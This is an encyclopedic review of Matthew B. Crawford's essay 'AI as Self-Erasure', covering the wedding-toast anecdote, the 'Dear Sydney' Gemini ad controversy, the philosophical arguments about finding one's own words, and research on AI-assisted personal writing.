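# Matthew B. Crawford's "AI as Self-Erasure": the essay, its argument and the evidence

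## Where the essay came from and how it was linked to an Olympics advertisement

*AI as Self-Erasure* is a 2024 essay by the American writer and political philosopher Matthew B. Crawford about people who let artificial intelligence find their words on personal occasions. Crawford argues that putting one's own life into words, in the first person and as it happens, is central to being human. He describes handing that work to a machine as self-erasure, in which a person is absent from part of their own life and words from nobody in particular fill the gap.

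Crawford, born in 1965, studied physics and then took a doctorate in political philosophy at the University of Chicago. He is a research fellow at the University of Virginia's Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture, and he also describes himself as a motorcycle mechanic. His best-known book, *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009), defends manual work. He followed it with *The World Beyond Your Head* (2015), on attention, and *Why We Drive* (2020), which includes a case against self-driving cars. He had therefore already objected to automating something people do for themselves before he wrote the essay on language models.

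He first posted the essay on Archedelia, his Substack newsletter. *The Hedgehog Review*, his institute's journal of culture, then ran it as a web feature on June 11, 2024. Crawford mentions a talk the philosopher Talbot Brewer gave at the institute in April, so he must have finished the essay between that talk and early June. He has kept writing about AI since. Leithart (2026), in *Ownership After AI*, discusses a December 2025 essay in which Crawford asks who will own "the means of thinking".

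The technology in question is the large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Developers start with a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and run an enormous quantity of text through it, much of it from the internet. The network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation a little more probable. To write a toast, the finished model calculates how probable each possible next piece is, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the toast is done. Crawford describes this process but leaves out a later stage, in which developers train the model on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers so that it follows instructions and writes in a manner the raters like. What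 ChatGPT can write about a particular bride depends on what the user types in about her, and the rest of the toast comes from patterns in other people's writing.

### A toast that a father did not give

Crawford opens with "deaths of despair" and falling birth rates in the West. He offers what he calls a hunch that one cause, among many, is the feeling that the world is already full and has no place left to grow into. He then describes a small dinner in Grand Rapids, Michigan, a few weeks earlier, where he sat next to a man whose daughter had just married. The man had wanted to give a good toast at the reception, so he gave ChatGPT a few facts about her life. It produced a pretty good toast, maybe better than the one he would have written, but in the end he didn't use it and wrote his own.

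Crawford finds the refusal "telling". He writes that reading out the machine's speech would have been "to not show up for her wedding, in some sense", and that the father would have been missing from a significant moment in his own life as well as hers. The essay ends by returning to him as proof that people are still free to say no.

The story is weaker evidence than its place in the essay suggests. Crawford reports what the man did but supplies the reason himself, without giving the man's own account of why he dropped the toast. The man may have felt what Crawford thinks he felt, but he may also have worried that a guest would notice, or found that he could do better once he had a sample in front of him. One second-hand anecdote can illustrate a claim about what speech is for, but the support for that claim has to come from the philosophy that Crawford brings in afterwards.

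Some early readers saw the weakness in the anecdote. On June 24, misterbee (2024) linked to the essay on the discussion site MetaFilter, in a thread also titled *AI as Self-Erasure*. Several people there admired it. One commenter was "not sold" on the anecdote, because the man had generated a sample and then written his own version, much as people have long done with books of model speeches. Another asked how the machine's help differed from that of a friend with a gift for toasts, and pointed out that most couples marry with the vows the officiant provides and nobody doubts their love because of it. (Crawford also dislikes ready-made phrases in print.) Other commenters objected to the essay's politics, especially its praise of authority and criticism of democratic leveling.

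### "Dear Sydney"

Google's "Dear Sydney", a television commercial for Gemini, first aired in late July 2024 as the Paris Olympics opened, more than six weeks after *The Hedgehog Review* ran the essay. Crawford therefore cannot have been responding to the commercial, though the resemblance between the two makes it easy to take him for one of its critics.

In the commercial, a father talks in voiceover about his young daughter, who is a runner like him and a devoted fan of Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone, the American hurdler and Olympic champion. He first uses Gemini to look up ways to help the girl train, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini is the parent nobody asked for in now-pulled Olympics ad*. The girl also wants to show her hero some love. TVLine's *Google Pulls Controversial 'Dear Sydney' TV Spot* quotes the father as saying that he is "pretty good with words" but that this "has to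 be just right". He asks Gemini to help his daughter write a letter telling McLaughlin-Levrone how inspiring she is. He wants the letter to mention that the girl plans to break McLaughlin-Levrone's world record one day, and he passes on the girl's message, "sorry, not sorry", before Gemini produces a draft.

The complaints began within days. Shelly Palmer, a professor of media at Syracuse University, wrote a blog post titled "Why Google's 'Dear Sydney' Ad Makes Me Want to Scream". *Google's Olympics ad was designed to be uplifting* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) quotes Palmer's main objection, that the father was teaching the girl to rely on AI when he could have guided her to use her own words. Palmer also worried more broadly that human language and culture would grow poorer as more people let AI write for them.

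Linda Holmes, a critic at the American public broadcaster NPR, tried the father's prompt in Gemini. In *The antithesis of the Olympics*, Holmes (2024) found the resulting letter boring and obviously machine-made, with lines such as "Watching you compete is like witnessing magic unfold." She found its only spark of personality in "sorry not sorry", the girl's own phrase, which the father had included in the prompt. This is poor evidence about how well such programs write, because it is a single trial of a 2024 model by a reader who says outright that she dislikes generative AI, and later models write better. Her observation about the phrase still holds up, because nothing else in the prompt was peculiar to the girl.

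Holmes would have preferred that a parent sit down with the child and ask, for example, when she first saw Sydney compete, or what it looks like to her when Sydney goes over a hurdle. Holmes sees a fan letter as a gift that bad spelling does not spoil. Alexandra Petri, a humor columnist at *The Washington Post*, made much the same point more forcefully. In extracts in MediaPost's *Google's 'Dear Sydney' Gets the Apple 'Crush!' Treatment*, Petri says she wants to throw a sledgehammer into the television, and that a girl who already knows she wants to say "sorry, not sorry" has more to say than Gemini ever will.

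Google replied that AI can enhance human creativity but can never replace it, and that the commercial was meant to show Gemini providing a "starting point, thought starter, or early draft". The news site Axios considered this defense fairly in *Google Olympics ad sparks new ire over generative AI*. The commercial mentions a "draft to get you started", many people freeze in front of a blank page, and anyone can make a draft more personal afterwards. Google also said that the commercial featured a real-life track enthusiast and her father, according to Axios' *Google yanks Olympics ad about AI-drafted fan letter*. But the father's own line weakens the defense, because a man who says he is pretty good with words and wants the letter just right does not sound like someone stuck at a blank page.

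Not everyone disliked "Dear Sydney". System1, a firm that tests advertisements, gave it 4.4 on a scale with a maximum of 5.9, a score it calls "strong", and one of its executives praised the commercial for putting people ahead of the product. The scale estimates how much an advertisement will help a brand grow over the long term, so the score has no bearing on the critics' view that a child should write her own fan letters. It is still a reason to be careful about assuming that a week of angry posts and columns represented the viewing public.

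After the critical posts and columns, Google took the commercial out of its Olympics rotation. Webster (2024), in *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt*, reported the decision on August 2, one week after the ad first aired. The company said that the ad had "tested well" but that it was acting on the feedback. The video stayed on YouTube with the comments switched off.

### How the two stories met

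L. M. Sacasas, who writes *The Convivial Society*, a newsletter about technology and moral life, linked the essay to the commercial. In *Re-sourcing the Mind*, Sacasas uses Crawford's wedding toast as an example of the personal writing that people now give to LLMs, and argues that giving it to them is most tempting to people who have stopped stocking their own memories. Sacasas remarks in passing that technology companies plainly want their products used this way, and cites the Gemini commercial as evidence in a footnote. Sacasas mentions there that the commercial had been running during the Olympics, so the piece appeared no earlier than the last days of July. It was out by August 4, when another MetaFilter member, ndr (2024), linked to it in a thread also headed *Re-sourcing the Mind*. About an hour into the thread, a commenter brought up the Google commercial, and another soon added a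 link to Petri's column.

Sacasas describes a father who told Crawford "how he had used Chat GPT to craft a toast", but leaves out the father's refusal to use the toast, which for Crawford was the whole point. This omission makes the man in Grand Rapids seem like the man in the commercial. At least one of Sacasas's readers assumed the father had delivered the toast. She wrote that the story broke her heart, and that a toast in his own words could have been a keepsake for his daughter.

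The two fathers are close to opposites. The father of the bride rejected the machine's words because he was speaking for himself, to his own daughter, on an occasion when it matters a great deal who is speaking. The father in the commercial accepted them to speak for the girl. Even if he had written the letter well without Gemini, she would still have been missing from it, apart from her one joke. Gemini makes her absence worse, but it began when the father took over the writing.

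Crawford's argument only partly overlaps with the case against "Dear Sydney". Palmer and Holmes mostly worried that a child who never struggles with a letter will not learn to write one. That concern does not apply to the father of the bride, who could already write a toast. Crawford's argument does not fit the girl well, because self-erasure means choosing to let something else speak for you, and in the commercial the girl's father makes that choice.

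Google said that Gemini was there to supply a first draft for someone who would then do the writing. In these two stories, the father in Grand Rapids comes closest to using an LLM that way. He asked for a draft, read it and then wrote his own toast, but Crawford counts him as a man who refused. Crawford does not say whether the toast used any of the draft, or what he would think of a father who kept half of it.

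## Why it matters who finds the words

Crawford never sets out his argument in steps, and he moves quickly between Aristotle, Charles Taylor and Heidegger. Put in order, the argument has four premises:

1. Being human is an activity, and using language is central to it.
2. People who speak for themselves look for words that do justice to what matters to them.
3. The search partly reveals, and partly shapes, what they end up expressing.
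4. Nobody else can carry out the search for them.

If all four hold, a father who reads out ChatGPT's toast has skipped the part of the job that only he could do, and in that sense he is absent from the occasion. Someone who does this habitually is absent from more and more of their own life, which is self-erasure. Requiring a habit is a charitable addition to Crawford's argument, since one AI-written toast can hardly erase anyone. Crawford writes only that letting an AI articulate our lives for us "suggests self-erasure of the human", and he doesn't say how much a person can hand over before the word applies.

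Crawford's argument does not depend on the machine writing badly, so better models would not weaken it. He accepts that the machine's toast may have been better than the father's, and he tells readers to put aside the poor quality of much of the text that LLMs learn from.

### What the search is supposed to do

Aristotle used the word *ergon* for the work characteristic of a thing or a role, such as playing the flute for a flute player. He argued that human beings have an *ergon* too, which is activity guided by reason. Crawford emphasizes language. His evidence is the handful of children who grew up without human company and never learned to speak, and who in his view resembled humans "in form only". These cases give him little help, because the children never acquired a language, while a father who reads out an AI toast still has his. Crawford grants that LLMs won't return anyone to a state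 before speech. He needs only the milder claim that putting one's life into words is part of living it, so a person can lose something by handing over that task even when the result is good. He quotes Tocqueville's fear of a benevolent power that would "save [us] the trouble of living".

The second premise comes from Taylor, the Canadian philosopher who wrote *The Language Animal* (2016). Taylor observes that speakers are "continuously responsive to rightness". If a listener objects that you have used the wrong word, you see why the objection matters even if you reject it. Crawford applies this to the toast. The father wants to say something true that will also please, perhaps an anecdote that captures how he and his daughter get on. It should be warm without being maudlin, and it may hint at old conflicts. He wants to risk enough to show that he trusts her and the guests, without over-sharing.

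The argument depends most on its third premise. Taylor traces what he calls the designative view of language, in which thoughts come first and words label them, to Hobbes, Locke and Condillac. In the constitutive view, which he takes from Hamann, Herder and Humboldt, language makes "new purposes, new levels of behavior, new meanings" possible (Taylor's book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Language Animal*). *C. Taylor, The language animal* (Wolf, 2018) explains that, for Taylor, articulating something is what makes it possible to notice it in the first place. This is why Taylor says that "discovery and invention are two sides of the same coin".

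Crawford applies this to the father, who may come to see his relationship with his daughter more fully by working to describe it. Crawford also applies it to memory. Something he did at eighteen seemed courageous to him then but now strikes him as "dickishness", and at other times he tries to look back on his younger self with kindness. People revise their past this way by finding new words for it, mostly in their heads. On this view, a person who always accepted a ready description would have fewer chances to notice that the old one no longer fitted.

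Taylor's theory doesn't fully support Crawford's use of it. Prospect's *How words shape our world* (2016) gives the example of people changing what was possible in the world by extending the word "marriage" to same-sex couples. A whole society did that, and it doesn't follow that each speaker must compose each sentence. Wolf also complains that Taylor makes the idea of language too broad by including feelings, gestures, rituals and music. This breadth is awkward for Crawford, because a father who reads a machine-written toast may be missing from its words, but in Taylor's sense he still expresses a good deal by walking his daughter down the aisle, dancing with her and crying as he reads.

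Many people who use AI for personal messages describe the experience in the terms that Taylor rejects. In *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) studied 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication, which most often portrayed AI as a translator. "The feeling was already there", wrote one Reddit user, who wanted help only with the wording. Wang and Luppi therefore separate "feeling labor" from "articulation labor", the work of turning a feeling into language that a partner can take in. They argue that a person can get help drafting a message but cannot have someone else feel on their behalf.

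Public posts cannot settle whether the feeling was complete before the words came, because the people who wrote them had a reason to defend what they were doing. Another user in the collection knew they were sorry but couldn't find a way to say so that didn't sound defensive. Taylor could answer that perhaps it sounded defensive because the person still felt defensive, and that a few more failed attempts would have brought this out. A tactful version from ChatGPT hides that defensiveness from both partners. This is a good answer for some apologies, but other people know what they feel and are just bad at phrasing it, and for them the third premise is much weaker. Wang and Luppi also do not think the task divides cleanly into a person who supplies the feeling and an LLM that supplies the words. Choosing the words means guessing how the partner will take them, so the LLM ends up interpreting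 the partner as well.

### Would a human ghostwriter be any better?

Crawford points out that things matter to people and do not matter to an LLM or a parrot, but his argument about the toast would hold even if LLMs cared a great deal. Suppose the bride's godmother, a professional speechwriter who has known her since birth, writes the toast, and every line is true and affectionate. The father still hasn't looked for the words, so by the fourth premise he is as absent as he would be if ChatGPT had written it. The bride is better off in one respect, because somebody who loves her, though not her father, has thought about her.

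Critics can object that politicians have hired speechwriters for generations, and few people think that they erase themselves by it. Crawford's best reply is that a president speaks for a government, while the father of the bride speaks only for himself. The president's audience knows that staff wrote the speech, and mainly wants to know whether the president will stand by it. But if Crawford replies this way, he must also disapprove of the godmother's toast, and accept that LLMs have made an old lapse easier rather than invented a new one. Wang and Luppi make a similar point about greeting cards and eloquent friends. They think AI help is new in its scale, its speed and how easily people can conceal it.

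A good speechwriter would also complicate the fourth premise. She would probably talk to the father for an hour first, and he might remember things he had forgotten and decide which of them mattered. He would have done part of the search aloud, with her help.

Crawford borrows one of Heidegger's two terms for these kinds of help. He writes that with an outsourced toast some entity has "leaped in" and relieved the father of the task of being human. The phrase comes from section 26 of *Being and Time* (1927), where Heidegger describes two extreme ways of looking after another person. Someone who leaps in takes over whatever the other was dealing with. The other steps back, later either accepts the finished thing or is rid of the matter altogether, and can become dependent, perhaps without noticing. Someone who leaps ahead gives the other's "care" back to him instead of taking it away, so that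 he understands it better and is free to take it up himself. Heidegger adds that most of life with other people lies between these extremes, in mixed forms that he doesn't try to classify.

Crawford uses the phrase "leaping in" loosely. For Heidegger, leaping in is something one person does for another. Crawford attributes it to *das Man*, the anonymous "they", but Heidegger introduces the "they" in section 27, where he writes that it "disburdens" people. Crawford has combined the two passages. Heidegger's account of leaping in fits the godmother better than it fits ChatGPT. Heidegger also treats leaping in as a large part of ordinary life, mostly in practical matters, so calling something leaping in does not by itself show that anyone has lost themselves.

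The omission of leaping ahead matters more, because the idea would have given Crawford a way to tell good help from bad. In *Care as the being of existence*, a university lecture from January 1926, Heidegger applied the same contrast to his own teaching, saying that a lecturer can only awaken understanding in listeners, not produce it. The reader of Sacasas who found the story of the toast heartbreaking, a psychotherapist, gave a more everyday example. She had suggested to a friend's husband how he might open a conversation with his adult daughter, and he asked her to write down what she had said so that he could use her wording in a letter. She refused and left the writing to him, but she helped a good deal by listing things to consider, such as asking his daughter what still made her angry and being willing to apologize.

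### Why people hand the words over

Sacasas shares this view of language but argues for it slightly differently. He calls the effort of finding words the "labor of articulation" and says it shapes what people think and feel, unlike dictation, in which a person already has the content and only needs to write it down. In his account, the labor also involves others from the start, because to explain myself to you I have to be honest and pay attention to you, and in doing so I come to see myself more clearly. Like Crawford, he draws on Talbot Brewer, from whom he takes the idea that dependence on LLMs puts the self "out of play".

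Crawford says little about why anyone would want this, beyond the difficulty of finding the right words. Sacasas tries to explain it with Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered King Thamus writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that people who relied on it would stop exercising their memories and would seem wise without being so. Sacasas thinks this loss prepared the way for LLMs in two ways. Writing moved memory out of people's heads and so produced the stores of text on which developers train the models. It also left people with less in their heads to draw on when they have something to say. The more inadequate they feel, the more tempting they find it to let a program speak for them. His remedy is to "re-source" the mind by deliberately stocking the memory, as students of classical rhetoric did.

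Relying on Thamus is risky, as Sacasas acknowledges by citing the critic Neil Postman, who called Thamus a one-eyed prophet for seeing only the harm in writing. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, a working paper on AI in scholarly writing, observes that the warning survives only because Plato wrote it down. Sacasas also offers no evidence that people with emptier memories outsource more. The father in Grand Rapids doesn't fit the theory well, since he had a whole childhood to draw on. He more likely lacked confidence that he could make a speech out of it, and Sacasas does allow that a sense of inadequacy may have many sources. If Sacasas is right about the temptation, though, telling people to write their own toasts will do little good. They need some practice and the belief that a plain toast is good enough.

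### Copied toasts, reworked drafts and questions

Crawford's argument applies most easily to a toast copied whole from a book of model speeches. The father used a little judgment in choosing one that fit, but he didn't look for anything particular to his daughter and learned nothing about her. ChatGPT's version, read out unchanged, is not very different. It includes facts about her that he typed in, and choosing them took some thought. But those facts also make it easier for everyone, including the father, to overlook how little of the rest is his.

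Few defenders of AI writing recommend that. They say the draft is only a start, as Google did of "Dear Sydney". *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites an online discussion of wedding vows in which some people called AI help "icky" and others thought that personalizing an AI draft was no different from adapting sample vows. The study then tested how far people can make such a draft their own. Its 81 participants chose tasks such as vows or an apology and listed the details they wanted to include. For some tasks they wrote the text alone, and for others they edited a draft that an OpenAI model had made from their notes. Their edits included changing "cozy" to "comfortable" and "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man".

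A computer measure of style showed that editing had moved the texts toward each participant's own way of writing, more than toward other people's. The edited texts were still closer to the machine's style than to the writer's own. Yet participants rated them as just as true to their style as the texts they had written alone. For such writing in future, 58 participants preferred to edit a draft, 20 to write alone and three to use the draft unedited.

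The study is weak support for Crawford's supporters, who could read this as erasure that people don't notice. The participants used made-up details, nobody was going to receive the apologies, and the measure compared texts on different subjects. Style also differs from articulation, since a man can use sentences that sound like ChatGPT to say something he has only just understood about his daughter.

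Fourie has a better objection to the first-draft defense, because it concerns what the writer thinks and not how the text sounds. Someone who reads a finished draft before forming a view of their own has a changed task: they now compare revisions with an existing text when they might have been working out what to say. Fourie models the effect in an equation:

perceived quality = true quality + α × (similarity to the first draft) + random error

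The weight α measures how much credit a new version gets merely for resembling the draft, and it rises when the writer is unsure. Fourie conjectures that it also rises when the writer's judgment is weak. The draft is also a default, so a writer who has one can stop at any time, whereas a writer with a blank page has to think to produce any text at all. If ChatGPT builds the toast around the daughter's love of hiking, the father may spend the evening improving the hiking story and never write about the year when they barely spoke.

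Fourie says nobody has tested this on scholars, and none of his evidence involves people writing toasts. In the nearest experiment he cites, some of the 2,582 participants wrote about a public question with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Their opinions ended up about 0.4 points closer to that side on a five-point scale, and warnings made no measurable difference. Fourie advises writing one's own account first and asking for help with the language afterwards. The father in Grand Rapids got the AI's draft first and still threw it away, so people can resist a first draft's influence.

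An AI that only asks questions avoids most of the difficulty. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) had 401 people write a letter of thanks or a reflection on what they were grateful for, with one of two kinds of AI help. One version asked questions when the writer had been idle for 20 seconds, such as how a friendship had affected a hobby. The other completed sentences after about one second. For a letter that began "Dear Baba", it suggested "thank you for always being there for me", which would suit almost any parent. People who got questions felt more strongly that the writing was their own, but those who got suggested wording found the system easier to use, and their mood improved more.

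All four premises still hold when the program asks questions. The writer looks for the words and discovers whatever there is to discover, and the program comes close to what Heidegger meant by leaping ahead. Holmes wanted a parent to do the same for the girl in the Gemini commercial. The study is limited evidence, because nobody in it wrote without AI, and the two versions differed in timing and layout as well as in what they offered. Questions also influence what people write about, since someone asked about a friend's effect on their hobby will write about the hobby. Still, Crawford's argument gives him no reason to object to a program of this kind, so the argument cannot be a case against LLMs as such.

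### Speakers who need help

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. Many people who have it know what they want to say but cannot produce the words. A father with aphasia who uses a program to suggest phrases, and shakes his head until the right one comes up, is hard to describe as absent. He shows what Taylor calls responsiveness to rightness more plainly than a fluent man reading out a smooth speech. His case weakens the first premise if Crawford means that people are human in proportion to their command of language, and the remark about children who are human "in form only" suggests that he may. The argument is easier to defend if it depends on people caring whether the words are right. The fourth premise would then also have to change, to allow someone else to produce the words as long as the speaker can reject them.

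People who speak in a second language raise a related problem. Fourie imagines a researcher who needs three hours to write a page of publishable English, where a native speaker needs one. He distinguishes between having an LLM put the problem into words at all and having it turn an account she already has into good English. She can hand over much of the second job and still do the first herself. A father who writes his toast in Spanish and has Gemini translate it for his English-speaking in-laws has still searched for the words himself.

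The strict reply is that the two jobs cannot be separated. Fourie attributes a version of this to the economist Deirdre McCloskey, who holds that writers discover their arguments by writing them out. Taylor would add that translating a sentence changes what it can convey. Both points are fair, and the father may lose a joke or some of the affection in translation. But without it, he would have to speak in English too limited for what he means, and less of him would come through.

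### Vows and borrowed poems

Traditional wedding vows are the hardest case for the fourth premise. The couple did not write them and often repeat them after the officiant a few words at a time, so the premise, read literally, implies that they are absent from their own wedding at the moment they marry. Crawford can't want that conclusion. He begins the essay by praising the culture people are born into, which their ancestors built with them in mind and which initiates them into its language. Sacasas has the same difficulty, since a well-stocked memory is full of other people's sentences. According to Prospect, Taylor even holds that self-awareness grows out of an understanding people already share with others.

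Crawford's best answer is that vows serve a different purpose from toasts. When the bride says "I do", she is making a promise by saying the words, not describing her feelings or trying to discover them. Nobody else can say the words for her, and they may have more force because her grandmother said the same ones. Vows that a couple write themselves are closer to a toast, and the argument applies to them as it does to toasts.

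That answer doesn't cover a borrowed poem. Suppose the father reads thirty poems and stops at one that expresses what he has never managed to say about his daughter. He has searched and judged the fit without writing a line, and he may understand her better for it. So the fourth premise is true if it means that only I can decide whether words fit what I want to say, but false if it means that only I can find them. A critic can then reply that a father who asks ChatGPT for thirty toasts, rejects 29 and recognizes himself in the last has also judged the fit himself.

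Crawford could reply that everyone knows the poem is somebody else's, and that a father who reads one will usually explain in his own words why he chose it. This reply limits the argument to occasions when people expect the speaker's own account. It also permits more use of AI than he would like, because the father who used ChatGPT could say that it wrote his toast and explain why he picked that version. To object to that father but not to the one who reads a poem, Crawford has to say that it matters where the words came from, and that a poet meant them while ChatGPT's toast comes from nobody in particular.

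## Speaking as no one in particular

Crawford's second argument is that a father who reads out an LLM's toast lends his voice to an anonymous mass. Words borrowed from a poet or a godmother at least come from somebody. Crawford says that Heidegger's *das Man* has "leaped in" for the father, and he describes it as very much like "the Public" of the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. The two ideas differ, and the argument works better with Kierkegaard's.

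### *Das Man* and the Public

*Das Man* comes from the German pronoun *man*, the "one" in "one doesn't discuss money at dinner". Wrathall (2021), in *Anyone, the (Das Man)*, defines it as a society's understanding of how people ought to think, value and act, which no particular member can claim as their own. People follow it when they hold a fork the usual way and when they are shocked by whatever one finds shocking. Heidegger regards it as a permanent feature of human life. A person can come to live more on their own terms, but they still need the shared words and customs they grew up with.

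Kierkegaard disapproves of the Public, which he considers recent. In *The Present Age* (1962), an English edition of part of a long book review from 1846, he calls it a phantom, "an all-embracing something which is nothing". He argues that it could not have existed in antiquity, because people then witnessed events together and had to applaud or object on the spot. Newspapers made it possible, since their readers never meet but can still imagine themselves as one body with opinions. Unlike someone who adopts a party's view, someone who adopts the Public's view does not join real people who share the risk of being wrong.

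If an LLM is a kind of *das Man*, a father who uses its phrases is doing what every speaker does, and a toast he wrote alone would contain stock phrases too. The idea of the Public fits Crawford's complaint better, because the machine's toast expresses pride that nobody felt while composing it. But the father who reads it aloud takes responsibility for it in front of his guests, which nobody does for the opinions of the Public.

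Crawford connects these older ideas to LLMs through Talbot Brewer, a University of Virginia philosopher who specializes in ethics and political philosophy (Boston University's *Word by Word*, 2024). Brewer described LLMs as "the statistical center of gravity" of all language. Crawford narrows this to all the language on the internet, which includes both great literature and marketing copy. In his April 2024 talk, Brewer also used the term "degenerative AI", because he thinks language is the human essence and machines that produce it are aimed straight at that essence. Brewer is not a Christian, according to Crawford, but finds it apt to say that God is the Word and made people in his image.

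Brewer returned to the subject in "The Word Made Lifeless", a 2025 essay for *The Hedgehog Review*. According to Mars Hill Audio (2026), which released a recording of the essay, he rejects the view that people are themselves "stochastic parrots" who string words together by probability. Mars Hill Audio attributes that view to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

### A mass and a community

Crawford says in a parenthesis that a mass is distinct from a community, but he defines neither. The rest of the essay suggests that people in a community depend on one another in different roles, as parents and children do, and that the older ones hand down a language to particular newcomers whom they love. He seems to regard the members of a mass as interchangeable. Kierkegaard makes a similar distinction when he denies that a public is a nation, a generation or a community, all of which consist of particular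 people.

This distinction helps Crawford account for proverbs. Nobody knows who first said most proverbs, so an anonymous origin can't be the problem with a machine-written toast. But a proverb may reach the bride through a grandmother who used to say it and could explain what she meant. An LLM's phrases also began with particular people, many of them writing to friends or family, but someone who gets one from ChatGPT doesn't know who wrote it or for whom.

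Crawford opens with a hunch about birth rates and deaths of despair (deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol), for which he offers no data. The hunch relies on the same contrast. He starts from what the sociologist Richard Sennett called "the specter of uselessness", the feeling of being redundant at work, and imagines a deeper version that arises when impersonal forces seem to run the world.

LLMs can't have played much part, since both trends were well under way before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Birth rates have fallen in almost every rich country, while the rise in deaths of despair was sharpest in the United States, especially among people without a college degree. If a general feeling that the world is full lies behind both trends, it is hard to see why it led to so many overdoses in Ohio and so few in Italy. The supply of opioids explains that difference better.

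### From Wikipedia back to Tocqueville

Crawford traces this back through technologies that preceded LLMs. Around the turn of the millennium, he recalls, people admired "the wisdom of crowds" and expected a higher intelligence to emerge from the web. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier criticized that hope in *Digital Maoism* (2006), objecting less to Wikipedia itself than to the belief that an anonymous collective is wiser than its members. One of his examples was popurls, a site that gathered links from other link-gathering sites. On a day when the main news outlets led with a serious earthquake in Java, popurls gave at least as much prominence to a student's record for eating ice cream.

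Crawford uses Lanier mainly to explain why institutions like this arrangement. When Lanier worked as a consultant, clients who had once asked him for ideas began having him fill out surveys or adjust a collective essay instead. He concluded that people who are afraid of saying the wrong thing feel safer using a wiki, where no individual has to take responsibility. A manager who lets ChatGPT write layoff letters avoids responsibility in a similar way.

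Crawford leaves out the replies that appeared with Lanier's essay. Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, answered that individuals write it "exercising the judgment of their own minds". Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg pointed to the talk pages, where editors argue about an article in public. Editors who can answer one another look more like a community than a mass. Lanier's complaint fits LLMs better than Wikipedia, because ChatGPT's users have no talk page to consult.

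The sociologist Joseph E. Davis, who spoke at the same gathering as Brewer, said AI is moving into areas where people had already removed much of the judgment. In Crawford's account, schools treat education as an exchange of information, doctors follow guidelines, and dating apps turn the choice of a partner into search criteria. Davis and Scherz (2019) had already included the medical example in *Persons Without Qualities*, a journal issue they edited. One article there argues that quality management, an idea from manufacturing, has been changing clinical practice since the late 1980s by pushing doctors toward statistical reasoning and away from what they learn through knowing a patient. Crawford adds that guidelines often lead to worse results than experienced doctors would achieve, but he gives no figures, and a guideline can also stop a tired doctor from forgetting a step.

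In 1846 Kierkegaard complained that Germany had phrase books for lovers, and predicted that couples would end up "talking anonymously". People now use ChatGPT in much the same way, to word their breakup texts. Kierkegaard also thought people were becoming spectators of their own relationships. In his example, a father and son watch each other like players in a game. The father no longer curses his son and the son no longer defies him, so they never reach the forgiveness that might have followed.

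Tocqueville had written a few years earlier of an "immense tutelary power" that would look after people so thoroughly that they never grew up. Crawford (2024) quotes more of the passage in *Big Tech and the Challenge of Self-Government*, a Heritage Foundation paper published a month after the essay. Tocqueville says there that this power would resemble a parent's if it prepared people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them "in perpetual childhood". He was thinking of a government, which has officials and laws. Crawford doesn't address how this differs from *das Man* or the Public, which nobody runs.

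### What AI adds to an old complaint

If lovers were already talking anonymously in the 1840s, LLMs deserve special blame only if they do something worse. Crawford says only that AI "expresses (and advances)" a general tendency of democratic societies, but he could say more. A phrase book has the same sentences for everyone, so a lover who copies from it knows that he is copying, and his sweetheart may own the book. ChatGPT works the user's own facts into a new text each time, and she can't look it up. The newspapers of Kierkegaard's day mainly gave people opinions about public affairs, whereas an LLM can supply the words a father says to his daughter, even in the middle of an argument, one message at a time.

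History also counts against Crawford. Kierkegaard wrote that in his age a rebellion was "of all things, the most unthinkable". Two years later, as Walter Kaufmann stresses in his introduction to the English edition, revolutions broke out across Europe, and many thousands risked their lives in them. The forecast about lovers has not, in general, come true either. In 2024 a man in Grand Rapids still set aside a good toast and wrote his own.

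Davis's point also limits what AI can be blamed for. If a doctor only reads out a guideline, the patient loses little when a program reads it out instead. The patient had already lost the benefit of the doctor's judgment, and banning the program would not restore it.

### Likely words and new ideas

Crawford's description of LLMs as predictors of the next word covers only the first stage of training. After that stage, a model only continues text, so if someone types a request for a toast, it may produce three more requests. Developers next train it on examples of good answers. Then people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and developers train the model to give answers that this program scores highly. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often replace the human judges. The model attempts a problem many times,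 and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

The finished model still picks each piece of text from a set of probabilities. Training has shifted these toward text that earned good scores, so they are no longer estimates of what somebody on the internet would write next. They also depend on the prompt, so a request for a rude toast in the form of a sea shanty won't produce average web text.

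Recent mathematics makes "center of gravity" look even less adequate. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of simple equations where some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of them. The conjecture holds that even finding values that satisfy 1 percent is NP-hard, meaning in practice that a fast general method is unlikely to exist. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it for years. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes her first reaction, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". (A code here is a way of writing information with built-in redundancy.)

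By the end of the month she had studied the proof closely and described it more calmly. In a talk abstract that Aaronson (2026) posted in *Podcast about the Topic*, she called the new construction "Hadamard with a noise test", after the code it builds on, which has long been familiar in her field. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a broad form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) titled his post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and then had to explain to some readers that he meant "stochastic parrots" ironically.

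So LLMs can do more than return an average of what people have already written, but that doesn't settle the question about the toast. A father's toast depends on who is speaking, whereas a proof is right or wrong no matter who wrote it, and a computer can check it line by line. Even if ChatGPT wrote the most original toast ever given, the father still would not have looked for the words. Lanier drew a similar boundary in 2006. He thought collectives did best when they did not set their own questions and the quality of an answer could be judged by a simple result, and worse where taste and judgment mattered. Moshkovitz's other early comments fit this distinction, since she found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help.

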